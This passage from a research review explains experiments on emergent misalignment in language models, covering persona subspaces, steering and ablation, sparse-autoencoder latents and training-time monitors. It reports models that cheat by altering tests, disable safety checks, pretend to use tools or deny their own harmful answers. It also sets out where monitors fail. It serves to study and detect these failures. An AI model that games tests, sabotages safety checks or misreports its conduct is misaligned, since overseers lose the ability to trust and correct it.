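Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. No schedule gave clearly better behavior on other topics for the same or lower training loss. This result is consistent with the argument, but changing the schedule is a weak way to search, and the runs may all have reached the same solution.

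*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers a related explanation from experiments on synthetic tasks. Misalignment spread further between subject areas when the original model had learned the task well. Well-learned tasks may rely on computations that several areas share, so training in one area would also change the others.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results count against a simple version of the argument. Their models mastered the training task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. The broad solution may become dominant only as training continues.

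Nadaf tested whether the push toward broad misalignment is there from the start. The measure was a *margin*, the log-probability a model gives to a misaligned answer minus the log-probability it gives to an aligned one:

$$M = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer})$$

Nadaf calculated how the first step of training would change the margin on unrelated questions. Insecure code raised the margin more than the same code with an educational explanation, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. Ordinary chat answers raised it more than either. Most of the initial increase is therefore not specific to bad data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper from November, still describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

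### Finding the subspace before any bad training

Soligo and colleagues computed their directions from models that were already misaligned, so fine-tuning might have created them. In July 2026, Nadaf reported finding directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training, with a method called *contrastive teacher forcing*. Teacher forcing means that a model reads a fixed text instead of writing its own. The method has three steps:

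1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. The model reads that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless, harmful writer and once after a prompt describing a cautious, helpful one.
3. A program averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts one average from the other.

In the standard method for persona vectors, flattering and candid answers contain different words. Here the words are identical, so the difference in activations can only come from the text describing the writer. But a model can represent a writer as reckless without behaving recklessly itself, so the method needs a separate test of behavior.

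Nadaf used 12 questions each from medicine, finance, sports and code. Each question gave one difference vector from the activations at each of 24 layers, for a total of 288 vectors per domain. Nadaf then found the four perpendicular directions that best captured those vectors. Just as two directions define a plane, these four define a four-dimensional *subspace* of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

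To compare two domains, Nadaf used the angles $\theta_i$ between their subspaces:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.513 over the six pairs of domains and was lowest for medicine and code, at 0.479. Two random subspaces of this size would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

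Random directions are a very weak baseline, so an overlap 657 times the chance value is less impressive than it sounds. The descriptions of the writer also followed a common sentence pattern, which could have made the subspaces more alike. Subspaces that Nadaf built for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. Still, the result shows that the model represents a reckless writer in partly the same way across four subjects.

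### Removing the subspace during fine-tuning

For the interventions, Nadaf computed a separate version of the subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, with up to four directions per layer. While the model trained on risky financial advice, a program removed the part of each activation that lay in the subspace:

$$h \leftarrow h - \sum_i (h \cdot q_i)\,q_i$$

The $q_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, so the projection on each becomes zero. The program did this for every token throughout training, and Nadaf switched it off before testing the model.

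Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned across 83 questions. With the subspace removed, the figure was 0.0% in all three training runs; with a random subspace of the same size removed, it was 27.5%. The average coherence score rose from 86 to 96, so garbled text doesn't explain the drop in misalignment. Misalignment also stayed near zero after a second pass through the data (0.024%, against 25.3% without removal) and when Nadaf trained on extreme-sports advice instead.

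The random control is weaker than it appears from these numbers. A random four-dimensional subspace contains very little of a typical activation, much less than the persona subspace does, so removing it hardly changes anything. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace, and Nadaf acknowledges not having run one.

### Adding it to the untouched model

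Nadaf then steered the original, un-fine-tuned model with the strongest persona direction at the same three layers. As in the GPT-4o experiments, the strength α is a fraction of the typical length of an activation at each layer.

| Strength α | Misaligned with persona direction | Misaligned with random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
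| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of the answers were coherent at each of these strengths. At 0.50, fewer than 5% were coherent, so the rates at higher strengths mean little.

The direction can clearly cause misalignment, and at 0.30 it caused more than fine-tuning did. This is not very surprising, because Nadaf found the direction by describing a reckless writer, and many trait vectors bring out the trait described. The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning produces misalignment by the same mechanism.

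### Removing it after fine-tuning

Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned worked much less well. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about 36%, with a plausible range from 17% to 52%. Removing a random subspace left the rate at 28.2%. Nadaf suggests that the misalignment may also affect the model's answers through other routes, or that removal during use may be a weaker intervention than removal throughout training.

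Soligo and colleagues' results support the idea of other routes. Removing their direction at a single layer cut misalignment from 17% to 4%, while Nadaf removed up to four directions at each of three layers and had less effect. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different fine-tuned models. But Soligo and colleagues took their direction from a misaligned model, so it could include whatever fine-tuning had added or changed, whereas Nadaf's subspace could include only what was there before fine-tuning.

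### Why blocking the weight changes did nothing

Training adjusts weights by following the *gradient*, the direction of change that reduces the loss fastest. In another experiment, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from gradients instead of activations, so that the matrices that write to the residual stream could no longer learn to write along the subspace. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% after the same training without the restriction.

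Preventing a layer from writing along the subspace doesn't necessarily stop it from strengthening the persona, because it can write a different signal that the existing weights in later layers turn into the persona. Removing the subspace from the activations cancels the signal along it at the layers where it is removed, wherever that signal came from.

The rank-1 adapter that Soligo and colleagues studied fits this explanation. The vector it added had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, but the downstream effects of the two became more alike, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40.

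Weight changes along the persona subspace can still cause some misalignment. When Nadaf allowed no other weight changes, 11.5% of answers were misaligned, and the model learned the reckless financial advice less well.

### Three failed weight edits

A developer might prefer to train a model normally and then cut the bad character out of its weights. Nadaf tried three edits of this kind, measuring their effects with margins instead of having a judge grade new answers:

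- **Separating character from acting ability.** Nadaf looked for a direction that represented being malicious but not the ability to portray a villain, and removed it from six weight matrices in the original model. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23, while the margin for villain dialogue and similar text fell by 0.46. The edit therefore didn't selectively reduce misalignment.
- **Undoing part of the fine-tuning.** Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes in three misaligned models. This component made up only about 0.3% of the total change, and removing it didn't reliably reduce misalignment more than it reduced the trained behavior.
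- **Clearing the subspace in advance.** Nadaf removed the subspace from the same six matrices in the original model and then injected the persona direction. The margin began to rise clearly at the same strength as before, 0.15. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the region that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

All three edits rest on the same assumption as the gradient experiment, that a direction in the activations is also the right direction to cut from the weights, so their failures aren't independent. Two of the edits also changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, so the rest could still produce the persona. The last test injected the direction straight into the residual stream, where an edit to what the matrices write couldn't block it. The results show that this way of editing fails, but another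 might work.

Nadaf built one candidate, an eight-dimensional subspace, from the weight changes of three misaligned models. Preventing fine-tuning from writing to this subspace lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. But the judged rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The margin for portraying bad characters on request also fell, from 9.31 to 3.50. Nadaf didn't test removing the subspace after training.

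### Whether the subspace is necessary and sufficient

Nadaf concludes that the persona subspace is necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment. The injection experiment supports sufficiency in this model, at least in the sense that one direction per layer can produce misaligned answers without any training.

It is much less certain that the subspace is necessary, because removing it also eliminated the behavior that the training was supposed to teach. After ordinary fine-tuning, 90.2% of the model's answers to financial questions were reckless. Removing the subspace during training reduced this to 0.0%, though Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for the drop. The model never learned to give reckless financial advice, so it had no bad lesson to generalize, and the experiment can't show that the subspace causes narrow training to generalize broadly.

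Nadaf fine-tuned a model on harmless data with the subspace removed, and the model scored a perfect 1.000 on the task it was trained on. This is weak evidence that it learned the task, because the score measured whether the answers were aligned, and a model that had learned nothing would probably have scored just as well.

The model may also have learned the reckless advice without showing it. Nadaf tested it only after switching the removal off, which restored part of the activations that was missing throughout training. The bad behavior might appear only while that part is missing. Testing the same model with the removal still on would help settle this.

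Removing the subspace might also have worked by disrupting the model's default assistant character, since the subspace has an average cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction. Nadaf checked this by taking the assistant direction out of the subspace and repeating the training. The misalignment rate was still 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the overlap with the assistant direction doesn't explain the result. The removal could still have weakened the model's ability to take on any bad character, because Nadaf didn't test whether the model could still play a villain on request.

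All of this comes from one author's work on one 14-billion-parameter model, trained with LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt found that a similar removal reduced misalignment at two other model sizes, though not to zero. The main results also concern bad advice, not the insecure code that started this research. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, only 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. After training on the educational version, meant as a harmless control, 4.5% to 8.0% were.

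## Is a malicious persona the whole explanation?

Removing the persona subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment, so other causes may also contribute. Several accounts of the research give the persona a larger role. In 2025, OpenAI summarized its GPT-4o study by stating that "a misaligned persona feature controls emergent misalignment". According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, a single persona direction mediates the effect in Qwen2.5 models. Beckmann and Butlin make the strongest claim, calling persona vectors "gateway features", meaning single directions that determine which of a model's existing ways of responding are available in almost any context.

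Beckmann and Butlin argue that narrow training on insecure code can't teach a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the villain's answers must already be in the weights and training only has to make them accessible. This is a good argument that the misaligned model draws on things it learned earlier, but it doesn't show that a single mechanism, or even a few, controls access to them.

### Losing the helpful assistant

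In December 2025, OpenAI published results from reversing its search for the toxic persona. The researchers took the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most in GPT-4o after training on bad advice and added each one to the activations of misaligned models. Several of these latents restored good behavior.

Latent #−1, whose activation had fallen most, also worked best. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% across all the misaligned models, while the other successful latents made answers less coherent. On web text, it is most active on practical explanations in a tone much like ChatGPT's. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's message, where it is the strongest latent. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

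Six of the next nine latents concern answering questions or giving advice. The other three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial documents. None of those three is obviously part of a helpful character, so they may work by pushing the model toward sober prose, which rarely includes malicious characters.

The toxic persona latent can steer GPT-4o both toward misalignment and away from it. Many of the best assistant latents can repair a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original model does little to misalign it. OpenAI therefore describes the bad personas as actively driving misalignment and the assistant latents as protecting against it.

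A made-up example shows how both can matter. Suppose each character has a weight, and its chance of writing an answer is its weight divided by the sum of all the characters' weights.

| Situation | Assistant | Other harmless characters | Villain | Villain's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 9 | 1 | 1% |
| Weaker assistant | 9 | 9 | 1 | 5% |
| Stronger villain | 90 | 9 | 100 | 50% |
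| Both changes | 9 | 9 | 100 | 85% |
| Both changes, then a large boost to the assistant | 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 1% |

Weakening the assistant mostly makes other harmless characters more likely. This fits OpenAI's observation that subtracting latent #−1 made answers creative, abstract and whimsical. Strengthening the villain does much more damage, and weakening the assistant as well adds to it. In the last row, the villain is as strong as before, but the assistant is strong enough to outweigh it.

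The success of latent #−1 therefore doesn't show that its decline caused the misalignment, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. OpenAI also added the latent at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, without matching the amount the model had lost, which may have been much smaller.

Vetter and colleagues found the same pattern in open models, where harmful training weakened latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, adding a latent for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%. In Gemma 2, adding a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.50% to 1.25%. Politeness is much narrower than a complete character, so this also suggests that a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

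### Tracing individual answers

These searches start with latents whose average activity changed, but Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a latent's activity rose and how well it steered the model. The searches also need two versions of a model, one well behaved and one not.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI developed to avoid both problems. It needs one model that sometimes misbehaves, and pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each latent, the researchers estimate how much its activity on the prompt contributed to the bad answer.

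The direct way to measure this would be to reset the latent to its average level and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Doing that separately for about two million latents would cost too much, so they use an approximation:

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $a$ is the activation and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g$ is the rate at which the loss on the answer changes with the activation. If each unit along $d_i$ lowers the loss by 0.1, and the projection is 5 instead of its usual 2, the score is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. A latent with ten times as much influence per unit would score 0 if its projection were at its usual level. A high score therefore means that the latent could have caused the answer and was also unusually active. The researchers average the scores over the prompt's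 tokens, subtract the scores for the acceptable answer, and average the differences over all the pairs.

They first applied this to 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The 100 highest-scoring latents included more that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activity had changed most. The words most closely associated with them included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

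The second test used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both tests. Adding it to well-behaved models raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent the researchers tested. It is most active on heated political commentary, so they named it "provocative".

A villain and a flatterer seem quite different, so the overlap between them suggests that part of what looks like a malicious persona may be a more general tendency toward extreme responses.

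### Whether the characters blur together

The persona explanation usually assumes that fine-tuning changes which character the model adopts as the assistant but not the set of characters it can represent. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters and keep them consistent.

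They tested three versions each of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Every version answered a 30-item morality questionnaire as each of 100 characters, ten times per item. One character was a senior tour guide specializing in Himalayan flora, who rated statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" from 0 to 5.

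The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code, so the harmless control produced more than half as large an increase. A Big Five questionnaire gives better evidence that insecure code has its own effect. GPT-4o's use of the two extreme ratings on that questionnaire rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after insecure code but was 27.1% after secure code.

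The characters' answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as the inverse of the average spread among repeated answers. It fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, which means the spread roughly quadrupled, and by 60% after secure code. After insecure code, the highest and lowest of GPT-4o's ten ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and item, compared with only two after secure code.

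A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this. None of the four models had a detectable drop on a broad knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o made no mistakes when looking up numbers in a table. The differences between the characters' average ratings grew by 70% after training on insecure code, whereas one would expect them to shrink if the characters were merging. Costa and Vicente's results are more consistent with characters becoming cruder and less stable than with characters becoming alike.

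To look for a change inside the model, they recorded Qwen3-235B's activations on prompts for 1,000 characters. They estimated how many directions the characters vary along with the *participation ratio*:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If four components share the variance equally, the ratio is 4, and if one component has all of it, the ratio is 1. Moving every character the same distance toward evil wouldn't change the ratio, so a drop must have another cause.

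After training on insecure code, the ratio at the last layer was 10.5% below the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a point. Both also damaged the model considerably. Its coherence score on open-ended questions fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code. With one training run of each kind, this is weak evidence of collapse.

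Costa and Vicente compared models trained on insecure code with the original models playing toxic characters. When playing these characters, the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated both highly, along with nearly everything else. At least on this questionnaire, most of them didn't answer like the toxic characters tested.

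### Prompts far from the training data

If fine-tuning simply made a model evil, its answers should be evil on every topic. Li and colleagues tested this on 822 real user prompts that left room for a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine distance between each prompt's activation and the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how evil the answers were.

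Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73. Li and colleagues calculated that correlation at the best layer and after averaging prompts in groups of up to 20, so distance predicts the answer to any single prompt less well. In the advice datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which could explain some of the pattern, but the insecure code results didn't have this problem.

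They then compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models under an "evil" system prompt. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the system prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from taking on an evil persona. But the second average combines very different results. With the evil prompt, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma 3 and −0.66 in Olmo. Fine-tuning Olmo gave nearly the same value, −0.65.

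The distance result is good evidence against a persona that makes the model equally evil on every prompt, but it is compatible with one whose strength varies. The amount a rank-1 adapter adds to the model's activations depends on its input, so fine-tuning could strengthen the same persona direction more on prompts that resemble the training data. That would also explain why GPT-4.1 misbehaved mainly on such prompts after the educational version of the insecure-code training.

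Another result from Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a stable character. They added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which hardly changed the questions' meaning. The average evil score varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question, depending on the model. Neither distance from the training data nor the usual misalignment direction reliably predicted these differences.

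### Harmful models that call themselves safe

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and had each misaligned model choose whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fit it better.

Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned one every time, although they also gave harmful answers. Judged by the worst of ten answers to each question, the legal-advice model was harmful on 92% of questions and the security-advice model on 97%.

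The models also had to pick out their own answers. The financial model identified 99% of its most harmful answers as its own, and the insecure-code model only 14%. A malicious character could lie about being safe, so this doesn't rule out a malicious persona in all six models. But an openly malicious character is different from one that denies its own harmful answers, and researchers who rely on a model's description of itself would detect only the openly malicious one.

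### Misalignment from cheating on tests

All these experiments used data chosen to be harmful. A more realistic risk is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns during reinforcement learning to get a high score without doing the task. For example, it might alter the tests that check its code.

Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of such cheating, and a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Both had a misalignment score of 0% on the 44 questions that had revealed emergent misalignment, but they were more likely than honest versions to pretend they had used tools they didn't have, and to disable safety checks that got in the way of a goal.

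The toxic persona latent was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in honest versions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. Steering with this latent increased sabotage of safety checks but not deception about tools. When Wang and colleagues repeated their search using tests of deception and sabotage, they found two other relevant latents, one for characters who lie and one for descriptions of crimes. The toxic persona therefore accounts for at most part of the change.

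MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stronger result in 2025. Models that learned to cheat in the company's production training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with open models for the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models often learned to cheat but didn't consistently become highly misaligned. In one run, OLMo-3 7B scored 65% for misalignment on a test about framing a colleague but only 2.5% on the questions from Betley and colleagues. That looks more like a particular set of bad habits than a generally malicious persona. These behavioral results don't show which internal features are responsible, so it remains open whether persona features explain the effect in production training.

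### How few features, and whether they are the cause

The claim that a few features mediate misalignment depends partly on how researchers count them. Wang and colleagues kept the ten latents with the strongest effects, measured on one set of questions, so their search would have returned ten however many contribute. Other tests and rankings identified the deception, crime, provocative and assistant latents.

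Vetter and colleagues found four to nine latents per model that could cause misalignment, among only 25 to 39 hand-picked candidates. Random latents almost never did, so the ability to cause misalignment seems to be concentrated. Only a few latents are needed to produce misalignment on a given test, but far more may take part when fine-tuning produces it.

Steering can also exaggerate a latent's natural role. Steering with Vetter and colleagues' strongest latent caused far more misalignment in Gemma 3 than fine-tuning did, so it probably pushed the latent well beyond the level that training produces. In other models, some latents that were good at causing misalignment were poor at removing it from fine-tuned models.

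A fairer test would be to increase each latent in the original model by exactly the amount it rose after fine-tuning, and measure how much misalignment results. Researchers could also hold the same latents at their original levels in the fine-tuned model to see how much misalignment remains. If a handful of latents passed both tests on questions not used to choose them, there would be a much stronger case that they cause the misalignment seen after fine-tuning.

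## Detecting a character shift during fine-tuning

A direction can warn of misalignment even if it causes little or none of it. If the toxic persona latent reliably becomes more active in models that are becoming misaligned, developers can use it as a warning sign. The usual alternative is to question the model at each checkpoint, as Schreiber and Goldstein did every five training steps. That requires many answers and a judge to grade them, and it finds only the misbehavior that the questions bring out.

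### Three measurements

The *projection shift* is the change in a model's average projection on a trait direction during training. A program runs the same neutral questions through the original model and a later checkpoint, averages the activations of each, and compares them along a direction $v$ taken from the original model:

$$\Delta = \frac{(\bar a_{\text{checkpoint}} - \bar a_{\text{original}})\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

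In the earlier toy example, the flattery direction was (2, 1, 2), with a length of 3, and flattering and plain answers were 3 units apart along it. Suppose the model's average activation is (1, 1, 3) before fine-tuning and (3, 2, 2) afterward. The projections are (2 + 1 + 6)/3 = 3 and (6 + 2 + 4)/3 = 4, so the activation shifts 1 unit toward flattery, a third of the distance between plain and flattering answers. It moves about 2.4 units in total, so most of the change is in other directions.

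*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how strongly a fine-tuned model showed the trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed projecting the training data before any training. A program runs the original model on the answers in a dataset and averages their projections. If the average is unusually far toward dishonesty, training on those answers may push the model the same way.

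The remaining option is to follow a sparse autoencoder latent, by measuring its average activity on a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint.

### OpenAI's mixed-data experiment

Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to make latent #10, the toxic persona, more active. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, each with a different share of insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. When 5% of the answers (300 examples) were bad, the latent's activity rose substantially, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Visible misalignment required about 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

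The latent rose at a smaller share of bad data than misbehavior did, which the team describes as an early warning. But the team fine-tuned a separate model on each mixture, so the experiment doesn't show that the latent rises before misbehavior within a single training run. A developer who saw the latent rise would have reason to inspect the data, but wouldn't know whether the model was already harmful.

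Such a rise is worth taking seriously because the reward-hacking version of GPT-4o, whose latent was elevated, misbehaved on other tests despite scoring 0% on the main one. But similar latents in Llama rose slightly even after training on good medical advice, so an alarm needs a threshold based on harmless training runs. Also, 25% is not a safe limit for bad data, since data-poisoning attacks have changed models' behavior with much smaller fractions, as Wang and colleagues point out.

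### A monitor built from seven traits

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether projection shifts can identify dangerous checkpoints. They computed directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded the shift along each direction.

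To turn these seven numbers into an alarm, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers. They used four datasets to fit it, including insecure code and harmless math, and three others to test it. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 of the 468 test checkpoints exceeded that threshold.

| What the monitor used | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
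|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the overall activation change | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can learn rules such as "dangerous if harmlessness is down and power-seeking is up". Much of the seven-trait monitor's advantage seems to come from this flexibility, because with linear prediction the single "evil" vector was slightly more accurate overall, at 84.6% compared with 81.0% for the seven traits. The choice of traits also matters. A random forest missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when given seven random directions, and 36.9% when given seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality.

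The most convincing test showed that the monitor does more than detect that a model has changed. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous answers to extreme-sports questions and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. Safe training also shifted the models substantially. In Llama, the shift was 72% as large as the one from dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

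The alarm gives little advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous in the main test, four triggered it before they reached the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterward. It is mainly useful for deciding, with little computation, which checkpoints to give a full behavioral test.

### Predicting the spread from behavior

Developers may not need activations to predict how far a bad habit will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject. They then compared the rate of such answers on that subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate on another, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates roughly followed a line:

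$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's intercept and slope, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal cumulative distribution function, which spreads out rates near 0% and 100%. The same line often fit different models, so the team could fit it on four models and predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ of these predictions was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

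For sycophancy, then, a model's behavior on the subject it was trained on almost fully predicts its behavior on the other subjects tested. A projection shift would have to improve on that prediction to be worth measuring. But the line relating behavior on one subject to behavior on another can change with how the model is trained. For unsafe answers that spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Testing also requires the developer to know which habit to look for.

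### Screening the data first

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether persona vectors can identify risky data that contains nothing openly harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and one of the most wrong was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mildest math errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst.

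Before training, the team projected each dataset onto eight persona vectors. In every subject, datasets that were more wrong had higher projections onto the dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism vectors. A developer choosing between these datasets could therefore have used the vectors to pick the safer one.

The vectors failed on a subtler comparison, between training sets that made the same false claims but caused different amounts of misalignment. For each of 12 facts from recent news, the team wrote two training sets that asserted the same false version. In one, the answers came from a model instructed to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. In the other, they came from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Both versions projected further toward hallucination, dishonesty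 and manipulativeness than matching sets with the true fact did, but by about the same amount.

Methods that read the data as text did worse. A GPT-4o judge looking for harm flagged at most 1.2% of any false-fact dataset, and Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, flagged at most 2.2%. Both flagged between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. But this comparison favors the vectors, because the judge wasn't checking accuracy. A judge told to check the facts and given access to recent news might have caught most of the false answers.

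The screening also relied on a matching set of true answers. The team subtracted their projections from those of the false answers. A developer who already had a verified true version of every answer would have little need to screen for false ones. Comparing the data with the model's own answers to the same questions would be more practical, but it could also flag answers that correct the model's mistakes.

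The harmful cases differed from the others in whether the model still represented the true fact after learning to state the false one. The team measured this with a probe for truthfulness. Across the instructed datasets, excluding one about Pluto, the degree to which the probe still scored the true fact above the false one had a correlation of 0.96 with the misalignment rate. This measure predicts misalignment much better than the persona vectors do, but it is available only after training.

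### What could break a monitor

A projection gives no information about a trait that nobody chose to measure. Calibration has the same problem, because it must include some examples of harm. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when they withheld all the harmful-advice datasets from calibration, and 68.0% when they also withheld the extreme-sports data.

A *natural language autoencoder* does not need a fixed list of traits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions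 kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers rely more on themes that recur over several tokens and check their conclusions with other methods.

Directions can move during long training, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in pre-training. A monitor that keeps using the old direction would then underestimate a shift along the new one. Large changes in direction are less likely in fine-tuning because it is far shorter than pre-training. For extended training, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary sparse autoencoder with a crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary for several versions of a model.

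Even when the directions remain valid, an alarm threshold set for one kind of training may not work for another. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on LoRA training, where the shift builds up over about 60 steps. With full fine-tuning, the shift levels off within ten steps, and the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Applied without recalibration to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed all the dangerous checkpoints, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned from the start, and recalibration didn't make detection reliable for them. One likely reason is that the monitor measures change, and a model that is already misaligned may not change much.

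The starting persona matters for a similar reason. A company might fine-tune a model to play a sarcastic game character, whose normal answers could fall well outside the default assistant's range. A threshold set on the assistant could then raise constant false alarms, as the English threshold on the Assistant Axis did in other languages. A persona can also change how the model represents the trait. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) partly addresses this by building the probe's coordinates from many personas. For deception and sycophancy, probes trained in these coordinates worked better on new datasets than probes trained on raw activations, although a new dataset is a milder change than a new persona.

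### Monitoring at the laboratories

Anthropic has documented using sparse autoencoder features to monitor a production model during training, but the evidence for tracking persona vectors from checkpoint to checkpoint comes only from research.

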